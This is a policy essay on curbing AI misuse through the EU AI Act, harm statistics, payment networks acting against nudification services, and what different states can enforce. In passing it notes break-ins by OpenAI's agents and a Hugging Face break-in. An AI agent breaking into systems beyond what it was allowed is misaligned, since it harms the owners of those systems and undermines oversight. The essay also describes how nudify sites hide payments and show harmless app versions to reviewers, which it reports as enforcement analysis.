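Since December 2, the AI Act has prohibited systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

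The ban covers services built for this purpose, and general systems if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Officials can test for this from outside by repeating requests, as the Reuters reporters did. Their results might not be enough to prove a breach, though, because they asked for bikinis and humiliating poses, not nudity, and the ban concerns intimate parts and sexually explicit activities. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban more than it needed to enforce its existing rules. The ban does at least cover the private chats that were largely out of Ofcom's reach.

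### Counting the harm instead of the models

A criminal who uses a model to break into computers has no reason to advertise it, so a state may learn of it only from victims. Their reports are useful even when nobody knows which model was involved.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on November 24, 2026, that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the techniques were familiar and that ordinary good security would have stopped nearly everything it had seen (CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*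 (2026).

Japan has the clearest numbers. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*, 2026). That is about 52 a day, at least eight times the earlier rate. Japanese companies have to report such breaches, so the count doesn't depend on journalists noticing them. It may exaggerate the number of attacks, since one break-in at a shared software supplier can lead many of its customers to report. The count also doesn't prove that AI was responsible, though experts suspect it in many cases.

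These reports rarely identify the model because the victim never deals with it. The attacker gets code or text from a model on a private computer or through an account, and uses it against the victim. The victim's logs show a login, a network address and perhaps a malicious file. Code carries no reliable sign of which model wrote it, and if the technique is old, a person could have written it. If the attacker bought access from a reseller, even the developer's records lead to the reseller's account, not the attacker's.

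Investigators can occasionally identify the AI model used in an attack. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team found malicious software that sent requests to a Qwen model through Hugging Face. The requests were in the software, so the team could name the model. In other cases the developer discovers the misuse, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it found a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool against about 30 targets. Neither method is likely to work when attackers run an open model on their own computers.

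Harm statistics are therefore a poor basis for restricting a particular model. They are much better for helping a government judge how serious a problem is, which industries it affects and whether defenses are keeping up.

### Incident reports

The AI Act and California's SB 53 are both meant to get this information by requiring companies to report incidents, but they define an incident very differently. California's definition centers on catastrophic risks, such as death or injury from a loss of control over a model. Grok's images would probably not have qualified, though they harmed far more people than any incident of that kind so far. The EU's definition is considerably broader because it includes breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights.

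The public learns little from either system. California exempts the reports from its public-records law, and the state's emergency office has to publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027. The EU also treats the reports as confidential. Confidentiality encourages companies to be frank, but it also means outsiders cannot tell whether a regulator has received hundreds of reports or none.

Public databases fill the gap with news coverage. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs one of them. Its entry on Grok, *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026), is based on the Reuters investigation and has an AI-generated summary. Such databases are useful for finding cases but are a bad measure of how common they are, because a famous chatbot gets much more coverage than an obscure hiring tool.

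### Defending the targets

Some researchers think governments should focus mostly on this end of the chain. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Whether a persuasive email is marketing or fraud depends on who sends it, to whom and with what link, and the model that writes it doesn't have that information. An email provider sees more of this context, so Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defenses there.

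They also consider it impractical to keep powerful models out of the wrong hands for long, because training costs fall and every capable developer in every country would have to comply. A policy that depends on a few companies guarding their models can fail all at once, while stronger defenses help against attackers whether or not they use AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly looks for ways to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage.

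The British notice supports them on cyberattacks, since a hospital that installs its updates is safer whichever model the attacker uses. But Japan's figures suggest that many organizations had not taken such precautions. The burden also falls on people who did nothing to create the danger, and some of them cannot defend themselves. A woman whose photograph is online, for example, cannot install an update that protects her from Grok, so protecting her depends on acting against the service.

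Resilience is hardest to rely on against a biological attack. If infections doubled every three days and doctors recognized the outbreak after 40 days, about 10,000 people would already be infected when the first report arrived. Amodei warns that a defense could then take years. Officials can learn from harm statistics when harmful events are repeated and mostly survivable, but a pandemic would do too much harm for a government to learn that way.

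Supporters of resilience can reply that defense can begin before anyone falls ill. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers and sequences, and cities can test wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens. These measures would also work against an attacker who had no AI. But they have to be in place before an attack, and in many countries DNA screening has been voluntary. Until screening is dependable, there remains a strong case for testing a model's biological abilities before anyone publishes its weights.

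## Using payment networks to stop an AI service

Most nudification services give away a few pictures, but they depend on customers who pay for more. To accept card payments, a service needs several companies that check its identity and can drop it as a customer, and these companies have to follow the card networks' rules. A government that can't find a site's owner may still be able to cut off the owner's income.

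### How a card payment works

Suppose a customer buys a $10 bundle of image credits with a Visa card. The steps below follow *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a study of how online sellers of counterfeit goods got paid.

1. The customer types the card number into the seller's payment page.
2. A payment processor, which handles the technical side for the seller, passes the number and the price to the seller's bank.
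3. The seller's bank sends a request through the card network, in this case Visa, to the customer's bank.
4. The customer's bank sees the amount, the seller's country and a code for the type of business, and approves or refuses the payment.
5. About a day later, the customer's bank transfers the money to the seller's bank, which pays the seller after deducting fees.

| Company | What it knows about the seller | What it can stop |
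|---|---|---|
| Customer's bank | The name on the card statement, the business code, the country and the seller's bank | Its own customers' payments |
| Card network | The same details, for payments from every bank | Any bank that breaks the network's rules, through fines or expulsion |
| Seller's bank | The account holder's legal name, total sales and disputed payments | The seller's account |
| Payment processor | The seller's name, contact details and usually its website | The seller's use of the processor |

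Some processors pool many small sellers, so the bank deals mainly with the processor, which may be the only company that knows who each seller is.

The seller's bank has to refund customers if the seller disappears, so it charges risky businesses more. In 2012, a low-risk shop might have paid under 2% of each sale, while a high-risk seller could pay 10% or more, plus up to $2 per transaction. On the $10 bundle, the low-risk shop would pay less than 20 cents and the high-risk seller could pay $3. Banks also commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days. A service with sales of $1 million a month would have $300,000 to $600,000 held by its bank, and could lose all of it if the bank closed the account over illegal sales.

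Visa and Mastercard have contracts with banks, and the banks pass the networks' rules on to sellers. In 2021 Mastercard announced stricter controls on illegal content for adult sites (Verdeschi, 2021, *Protecting our network, protecting you*). Banks had to make sure these sites verified the age and identity of the people shown and reviewed material before publishing it. The rules also applied to sites in countries whose governments had never raised the matter. Mastercard also runs a shared list, called MATCH, of sellers whose accounts a bank has closed for reasons such as fraud or illegal sales. Banks check the list before accepting a new seller, and an entry normally stays there for five years.

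### What happened to spam sellers

The idea of stopping online abuse through payments comes from research on spam. A 2011 study found that three banks handled the payments for sites advertised in over 95% of the spam emails it examined. A spammer who lost a domain name could replace it within minutes for a few dollars, but finding a new bank could take weeks.

McCoy and colleagues then measured what happened when banks closed the accounts. Over about two years they tried to place 676 orders with 40 sales programs, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling pirated software. They completed 429, and the banks that issued their cards told them which bank took each payment. Meanwhile, drug and software companies made their own test purchases and complained to the card networks, which told the sellers' banks to act. In all but a handful of cases, the seller's account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

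| What happened after an account went out of use | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| The seller used another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| The seller moved to a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| The researchers could not buy from the seller again | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks. The share of sellers that apparently could no longer take payments after a complaint was barely higher than among sellers that had lost an account for other reasons. Among drug sellers, it was lower (4 of 32, compared with 26 of 141). Among software sellers, it was higher (6 of 16, compared with 8 of 44), which looks like a real effect but rests on very few accounts.

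The sellers' own messages are better evidence for software. In late 2011 one program told its advertisers that its bank had "stopped working" and that it would close until it found another. A forum user soon reported that all such programs had closed. The researchers think this campaign succeeded because one software company targeted every program and every new account a program opened. The drug companies' complaints were less thorough.

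The surviving sellers adapted. Some asked new customers for identity documents to keep out investigators, and one advertiser complained that only about 10% of orders then went through. By 2012 almost 70% of the drug payments carried a false business code, up from roughly 10% in 2010. One program selling software took payments through a Spanish car rental agency's account. Two others kept their banks by dropping only the products of the company that had complained. A few tried PayPal or Bitcoin, apparently without success.

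### Nudification services

In July 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published the first estimate of what nudification sites earn. Lakatos reviewed 85 sites for the article, *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*. Together they had about 18.5 million visitors a month and might have been earning up to $36 million a year. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. Some took card payments through Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram, either directly or through an intermediary called Luxury Fintech.

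Even the highest estimate is 16 cents per visitor per month. If everyone who paid bought a $10 bundle, about one visitor in 60 would be a customer. Cutting off payments would therefore not directly affect most users, though few owners would keep paying for servers without income.

Some sites were already disguising their sales. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) reported that Clothoff, one of the best-known, had passed off purchases as downloadable gaming content. G2A, the marketplace involved, suspended the sellers after reporters asked about them.

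In August 2025, 47 attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple about sellers of sexual deepfakes (State Attorneys General, 2025). They asked the companies to describe how they found and cut off these sellers, and to commit to doing more, including actively looking for them as well as responding to reports. The letter set no penalty. Five of the six companies did not immediately comment, according to Payments Dive.

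The letter had no obvious early effect. Ten of the top sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, up 4% from six months earlier, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*.

By 2026, the card logos on many nudify sites had become misleading. In *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group, identified 181 sites with a combined 40 million visitors a month. The 2025 study counted a different set of sites, so the larger total doesn't show that the market had doubled. ISD found signs of the payment company Square on 39 sites and PayPal on 20, but did not check whether the accounts worked. When it followed the payments at 28 of the busier sites, the card options led to cryptocurrency intermediaries, so customers saw a familiar checkout page while the site received cryptocurrency.

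ISD also found two other ways around the card networks:

- **Telegram Stars** are a currency inside the messaging app Telegram. Customers buy them through Apple or Google, so a bank sees an ordinary app store purchase. At least four of the 28 sites accepted Stars, and many nudification bots on Telegram accept only Stars or similar payments within the app.
- **"Dealers"** are people who take customers' money through their personal accounts on services such as Venmo or Revolut and forward it to the site. One site with more than a million visits a month recruited them through a public form, promising $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

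Officials could still learn a lot from test purchases. A $10 purchase at each of the 181 sites would cost about $1,800, and the card records would show who took the money. If a cryptocurrency intermediary took it, officials could ask that intermediary for the site's account details. If a few intermediaries serve most of the sites, as three banks once served most spam sellers, pressure on those intermediaries could disrupt many of them. ISD also found many sites that appeared to share an operator, so one successful trace might identify who runs several sites.

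The name on an account may not lead to the operator. One of the busiest sites had companies in England and Belize, and its terms of service invoked Estonian law. It also used one company to collect the money and another to provide the service.

#### Apps that change after review

Nudification apps that sell through the app stores depend on Apple and Google for both distribution and payment. In March 2026, ISD easily found nudification apps in both stores, and by June the same searches no longer turned them up. But in October, Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) reported that test accounts for a 13-year-old boy could get 135 apps capable of making nudified images. The project says these apps have had 5.5 billion downloads and earned $3.9 billion. Totals that large must include general photo and video apps that most people use for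 other things, so they are a poor measure of the nudification business.

In November, a WIRED investigation found a network of more than 400 connected apps and domains, many posing as everyday services such as language tutors or workout coaches. For each download, a server selected either the harmless version or the explicit one. Arriving through an ad on Meta's platforms appeared to be one trigger for the explicit version. Customers could pay with Apple Pay or Google Pay, but an app store reviewer or an official making a test purchase might see only a language tutor.

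Apple responded by strengthening its guidelines. The developer Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, objects that the apps already broke the old guidelines and that Apple's review process can't stop this kind of switch. That is a fair criticism of review before release, but Apple could do more through payments, because it holds the money from in-app purchases for weeks after the sale. Losing those earnings along with the account would deter a developer more than losing a single app.

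### Civitai's card processor

A payment processor stopped serving Civitai, a company that operates openly and wants to keep its customers. Civitai's users can buy "Buzz", a currency they spend on generating images.

In April 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned content depicting incest, self-harm and some fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also made content based on real people harder to find and stopped creators from earning money from it.

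These changes did not satisfy the processor. On May 20, Civitai told users in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that card payments would stop in three days. The processor ended service a day early, without warning. Civitai said that some payment companies treat generative AI sites as high-risk, especially those that allow adult content, even if it is legal and moderated. It planned to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers and said it had months of funds left.

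Civitai's April rules did not stop its payment processor from leaving, but Civitai kept them. When users asked why, it said that specialist processors would not even start talks without the rules.

On May 22, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced that the site would remove all models and images of real people, and described this as a condition for continuing talks with payment partners. The update also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which the president had signed that week. Neither law required a ban this broad. The Take It Down Act concerns intimate images, while Civitai also banned fully clothed ones, including fan art of Indiana Jones that looked like Harrison Ford.

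Payment companies got Civitai to remove its tens of thousands of models of real people within weeks, though no regulator had ordered it to. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, 404 Media predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of nonconsensual AI pornography, at least temporarily. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, another model-sharing site, then restricted pornographic content and celebrity models under similar pressure.

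Pressure from payment networks works on sites that sell something. People who share models for free, by torrent or on an archive, don't depend on a payment processor, and many of the models Civitai banned ended up being shared this way.

By October 2025, Civitai had turned Civitai Green into a separate site with no adult content and ordinary card payments, while its main site continued to allow adult content (Civitai (2025)).

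### Payment records for other AI services

Card and bank records show who paid whom, when and how much, but not what the customer did with the service. Their value therefore varies greatly with the kind of AI use.

**Rented computing.** A payment to a cloud company gives a rough idea of how many chips a customer rented:

chips ≈ monthly payment ÷ (price per chip-hour × 730 hours)

A payment of $1.1 million in a month suggests that the customer is renting about 750 H100s at $2 an hour each, or half as many at $4. If a customer split its order among unrelated operators to stay under the American licensing threshold, no operator would see the whole order, but a bank that handled all the payments could add them up. The bank would need a reason to do this, and the customer could use several banks.

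Small jobs are invisible in these records, since fine-tuning a mid-sized open model can cost less than $10.

**Resold model accounts.** A reseller opens accounts with a developer and sells access to people the developer would refuse, or who don't want the developer to know their names. The developer may notice one card paying for many accounts. If the card is stolen, the owner will eventually dispute the charge, but the reseller may have had weeks of use by then. If the reseller has a bank, the bank knows the reseller's name and can see many small payments coming in and larger ones going to an AI company. Many honest software companies have the same payment pattern because they build products on another company's model.

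In 2023 a seller on criminal forums advertised FraudGPT, a chatbot for writing scams and malicious code, for $200 a month. Sellers like this usually ask for cryptocurrency, so most of them won't appear in card records. A criminal who pays $20 a month for an ordinary chatbot appears there as one of millions of subscribers.

Payment records are most useful after investigators have a suspect. They can look for charges from a cloud company or a model host on the suspect's card, then ask that company for logs.

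### Paying without a card

Payment companies can't affect people who run downloaded models at home. Nudification sites mostly run on free open models such as Stable Diffusion, so a customer who loses access to a site can install similar software, though this takes more skill than uploading a photograph.

Cryptocurrency weakens this control but does not remove it. Most blockchains have a public record of transfers, but it lists addresses instead of names. Most people buy and sell cryptocurrency through exchanges, and many countries require exchanges to verify their customers. An investigator who traces a site's income to an exchange can ask the exchange who owns the account. Some sites make this tracing harder by creating a new address for each payment.

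One large nudification site uses USDT, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, to pay the people who advertise it, and claims to have paid them more than $2.6 million. Tether, the company that issues USDT, can freeze the coins at a particular address and has often done so for the police. It could therefore still freeze the funds of a site that switches from cards to USDT. Bitcoin has no issuer that could do this.

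Gift cards are harder to trace, because a customer can buy one with cash and send the code to a seller, who resells it at a discount. A site also loses some customers with each of these methods. When the spam sellers switched to unfamiliar payment methods in 2012, most buyers don't seem to have followed. Cryptocurrency is much more familiar now, and the intermediaries make it look like an ordinary card payment, so sites probably lose fewer customers than the spammers did.

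### Lawful businesses and due process

A payment company has little reason to examine a borderline seller closely. It earns a small fee from each sale but risks fines and bad publicity, so dropping the seller is often the safest choice.

In July 2025, Steam, the largest store for PC games, removed many adult games and adopted a rule against content that might break the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks. Itch.io, which sells independent games, hid all its adult titles from search while it reviewed them. An Australian campaign group had been lobbying payment companies about games that depicted rape and incest, but the stores' measures also affected lawful games on other subjects.

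Nobody clearly took responsibility for the decision to remove the games. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on game stores. Steam's owner, Valve, replied that its processors had cited a Mastercard rule on sales that could damage the brand. A developer whose game was removed couldn't tell which company to appeal to.

Enforcement is also uneven. 404 Media's *Stripe forbids sex work but profits from non consensual porn* reported that Stripe kept serving the AI image sites Civitai and Mage although its rules ban adult services. In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Mastercard's rules for adult sites, arguing that they harmed lawful sex workers.

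The due-process objection is stronger when the pressure comes from officials. A prosecutor who wants to close a business has to prove a case in court, but a letter to Visa could have the same effect without a hearing. In 2015 the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, urged Visa and Mastercard to stop serving Backpage, a site that carried adult advertisements, and both did. A federal appeals court ruled that his campaign violated the First Amendment. In a 2024 case about insurers and the National Rifle Association, the Supreme Court unanimously confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech.

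This history probably explains why the attorneys general's letter begins by affirming the companies' First Amendment rights. Their request has a stronger legal basis than the sheriff's did, because many states have outlawed sharing sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, while many of Backpage's advertisements were legal.

One proposed safeguard, the Fair Access to Banking Act, is a bill introduced in Congress in 2025 that would stop large banks and card networks from refusing lawful businesses for political or reputational reasons. It would protect adult game developers, and it might also protect an AI service in a country that has not yet outlawed the service's conduct, which is where the networks' rules are most useful.

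Procedural safeguards would interfere less with enforcement. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to give users reasons for removing their content and a way to complain. Payment companies could have similar duties to tell a seller which rule it had broken, allow time to fix the problem and have a different person consider any appeal. Officials could make their requests to payment companies in writing, cite the law involved and publish the requests afterwards.

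Giving detailed reasons for a suspension would help some sellers evade the rules, as two software programs did by dropping only the complaining company's products. Advance notice would also give a seller time to move its money. If a service makes sexual images of children, payment companies could reasonably suspend it immediately and hear its appeal later. They could have given Civitai, which had already changed its rules once to satisfy them, a longer warning without much risk to anyone.

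## What different states can reach

Visa, Mastercard and PayPal are American companies, so American officials can summon their executives and sue them at home. A Malaysian prosecutor could send Visa the same letter as the 47 attorneys general but would have far less power to follow up. Most stages of the AI supply chain are similar, because the main companies are in a few countries. Malaysia is an example here of the many countries that import nearly all their chips and models, though it has more data centers than most.

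| Stage | United States | China | European Union | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia directly; TSMC through export rules | Huawei and Chinese factories; imports | ASML, through Dutch export licenses | Imports; notice before re-export |
| Data centers and cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, partly abroad too | All sites at home; Alibaba and other Chinese clouds | Sites in the EU; few large clouds of its own | Sites in Malaysia and their grid connections |
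| Model developers | Most leading closed developers | Most leading open developers | Mistral; foreign developers that sell in the EU | Almost none |
| Sites hosting weights | Hugging Face, GitHub, Civitai | ModelScope | Hugging Face's French operations | None of the main ones |
| Products and payments | App stores and card networks | Domestic apps, UnionPay, Alipay | Large platforms, through fines | Internet providers, banks and courts |

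### The United States: long reach, few inspectors

Washington relies more on licenses and letters than on laws written for AI. It took Fable 5 offline with one letter, and its November rule on rented computing also rests on export law. The Commerce Department can use these tools quickly because it does not have to ask for public comments first. They also work abroad, since license conditions still apply to a chip in a foreign data center. But a later official can withdraw a letter just as quickly, and the courts have not settled how far this power extends to models.

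BIS can regulate a server in Malaysia but has few people to inspect it. In 2023, CNAS reported that a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS asked for more enforcement capacity in its budget request for fiscal 2027.

Using this power also gives foreign customers a reason to leave. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), a Chinese commentary, cites a Financial Times report that the Fable shutdown deeply affected how European companies think about American suppliers. It also reports that Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to a DeepSeek model. A saving that large would tempt many companies even without a shutdown, so the letter probably explains only part of the shift to Chinese models.

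### China: filings at home, a draft list for exports

Before offering a generative AI service to the public in China, a company must file it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The company tests the service itself and submits the results to the regulator's provincial office, which forwards them to Beijing. The national standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to discrimination. In a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse.

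Products that use someone else's filed model go through a simpler local registration. Since 2024, they have had to display the model's name and filing number. Under such a rule, Cursor would have had to name Kimi K2.5 when it launched Composer 2. An official who learned that a model was dangerous could also search for the products built on it. The EU's database of high-risk systems doesn't allow that search.

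The filing duty covers services offered to the public in China, but not a company's internal use or services offered only to users outside China. Uploading weights to Hugging Face is not in itself a service to the Chinese public, but the regulator usually knows about the model anyway because the developer also runs it as a chatbot in China.

Courts provide another check. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes a Supreme People's Court opinion under which providers of generative AI software are liable for harm only if they are proven to be at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous.

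Beijing has been less decided about weights that its companies release publicly. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness", but he also asked for security and controllability. Some observers took the call for openness as the final word, but *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) concludes that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two aims. Webster infers that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable, since Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. That seems right, though officials may also have lacked a procedure for reviewing such releases.

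Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change Beijing's mind, because anyone trying to reach many Chinese citizens online faces identity checks and surveillance. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely trigger. The same month, ChinaTechNews' *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had led talks on restricting the most advanced models, including open ones.

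On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理*, 2026). Comments closed on November 15. Until the ministries adopt the final list, anyone exporting one of these technologies must first register the recipient, the country, the purpose and the expected price. An exporter can do this for a sale to one foreign buyer, but a developer that publishes model weights has no single recipient to register.

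The draft restricts open models less than early headlines suggested. Technology that is already public is exempt, and new open-source releases would get a license almost automatically, according to 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Installing a restricted model in a foreign data center would need a license, but selling access to it over the internet would not. Washington, by contrast, treated such access as an export in its June letter to Anthropic.

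Even when a license is automatic, officials learn about a release beforehand and have a chance to object. Some items would be banned outright, including technology for generating malicious code with AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and designs for AI chips with stacked components. Any model that writes good code can also write malicious code, so the effect of the malicious-code ban depends on whether officials apply it to general models or only to tools made for attacks. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply but isn't doing so now.

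### The European Union: a large market and a small office

The EU has few companies at the start of the chain to give orders to. ASML is the main exception, but the Dutch government licenses its exports and decides for itself how far to restrict them. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* reports that, as of early 2025, the Netherlands had restricted spare parts for Chinese chip factories but had declined American requests to restrict servicing.

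Europe's leverage comes from its customers. The Commission's AI Office can act against any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, unless its model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. Moonshot would need an EU representative for Kimi K3 if the model counts as a systemic risk, as its size suggests.

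Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, goes through the office's three main powers, which it gained in August:

1. It can demand documents, such as summaries of training data. A developer that refuses or misleads the office risks a fine of 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million.
2. If the documents are not enough, or an expert panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary.
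3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The fine for breaking the rules is up to 3% of turnover or €15 million.

Each maximum is the higher of the two figures. The office can also settle a case by making a developer's promises legally binding, as EU competition officials do.

A fine of three percent of Alphabet's turnover would exceed €9 billion. The threat is much weaker for a start-up that earns little in Europe and gives its weights away, because it could leave the European market while its model stayed on European computers. Developers that sold a model in the EU before August 2025 also generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor.

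The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to do so (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. In September, after the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesperson said the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

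Staffing is the EU AI Office's obvious weakness. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 145 employees in July, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. If all 38 are approved and join those two units, the units will have 110 people between them. The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. With so few people, the office will have to concentrate on a handful of developers, as SaferAI, a group that wants stronger enforcement, advises.

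National authorities supervise most products, and many were late to organize. By March, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their single contact point was. Enforcement against American companies also brings political pressure. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, Donald Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

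### Malaysia: everything on its own soil

Malaysia controls what is physically in the country. Its customs service sees chips arrive, and Tenaga Nasional, the main electricity company, knows which sites have requested large power connections. Since July 2025, anyone re-exporting powerful American AI chips has had to give the trade ministry 30 days' notice. Malaysian officials can also get a warrant to enter a data center, whereas American inspectors need permission. If the importing country has the staff and wants to know, it is better placed to find out where a chip is than the state that licensed its export.

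Malaysia knows less about what the chips do. The operator may be a local branch of an American or Chinese company that keeps its customer records at headquarters. Models are harder still to reach, because the developers and the main hosts are abroad. Malaysia can threaten to block them, but it has about 35 million people, against the EU's 450 million, so a company loses little by leaving.

Blocking also has limits at home. In September 2024, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission told internet providers to stop customers from using foreign address-lookup services, such as Google's, to get around blocks. The public objected, and the government dropped the plan within days.

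### Getting records from another country

A regulator that needs a foreign company's records has several routes, and the slowest is often the only one that compels an answer.

| Route | Who can use it | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the company | Anyone | Days to weeks, if it answers |
| Preservation request between police forces | Countries in a contact network, such as the one under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime | Hours to days; the company keeps the data but hands nothing over |
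| Mutual legal assistance | Prosecutors, under a treaty or by courtesy | About 10 months on average |
| European Investigation Order | Most EU countries, among themselves | Up to 120 days |
| EU production order, since August 2026 | Judicial authorities in participating EU countries, to any provider offering certain online services there | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency |
| Direct order under a US CLOUD Act agreement | So far Britain and Australia | Usually days to weeks |

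Mutual legal assistance is slow because each request passes through a justice ministry in both countries and then usually a court. A request takes 10 months on average, according to the European Commission, but model providers typically keep prompts for only 30 days. The prompts may therefore be deleted before they can be handed over, unless the requesting state has asked for them to be preserved. Under the Budapest Convention, a preservation request protects data for at least 60 days, and for longer once the formal request arrives.

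These procedures are mainly for crimes. A communications regulator that has found a breach of a licensing rule normally can't use them. The police have to open a case first, and the foreign country may still refuse if the conduct is legal there.

Records in China are the hardest to get. Since 2021, Chinese law has forbidden companies to give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (深圳市商务发展促进中心, 2026), a Shenzhen government bulletin, reports that on August 19, 2026, the Justice Ministry also declared that the EU's investigation of the retailer JD.com, under a law on foreign subsidies, involved improper extraterritorial jurisdiction. A Chinese developer could therefore break Chinese law by answering a foreign regulator's questions, or the regulator's law by not answering.

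Even the EU doesn't always get the information it asks for. The European Commission's preliminary view is that the Chinese-owned shopping site Temu failed to comply with several requests for information about its EU activities and IT systems (Sorainen (2026)). But the Commission can at least fine a company that wants to keep selling in Europe.

### What governments share

Governments share methods for testing models more readily than records of who has what. An international network of AI institutes, whose members include the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, is developing common approaches to evaluation and documentation. In July, American and British testers jointly assessed the hacking abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found them well behind those of the most advanced models. They could do this without Beijing's help because the model was publicly available.

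For chips, the closest thing to a shared international system is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members agree on lists of sensitive goods and tell each other about some licenses they refuse. China and Malaysia are not members, and the United States set its main thresholds for AI chips on its own. No public system lets governments combine their records of chip sales or cloud customers, although Barnett considers international coordination necessary for tracking chips. One obstacle is that combined records would reveal military sites and commercial secrets.

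Newer proposals follow political blocs. Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries have signed. The European Commission supports the plan, but the Trump administration opposes international regulation (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). China has promised easier technology exports to members of its World AI Cooperation Organization. In practice, Malaysia might gain more from its neighbors than from either bloc. When Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines all blocked Grok within about a week in January 2026, X faced losing three markets instead of one.

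### One request, step by step

Suppose parents in Malaysia report that a companion chatbot is encouraging their teenagers to starve themselves. The app runs on a Chinese open model. A Delaware company sells the app and pays a second American company to run the model. At first the Malaysian regulator knows only the app's name.

| Start | Whom it contacts | What it wants | Likely time | Can it compel? |
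|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Its own testers | Saved conversations from test accounts | 2 days | Not needed |
| Day 2 | Malaysian police, who contact American police | Preservation of the seller's records | A few days | Only through the American side |
| Day 5 | The seller | A fix, and the name of the company running the model | 1 to 4 days for a first reply | In theory |
| Day 5 | Apple and Google | Removal from Malaysian app stores | Days to weeks | Partly, since both do business there |
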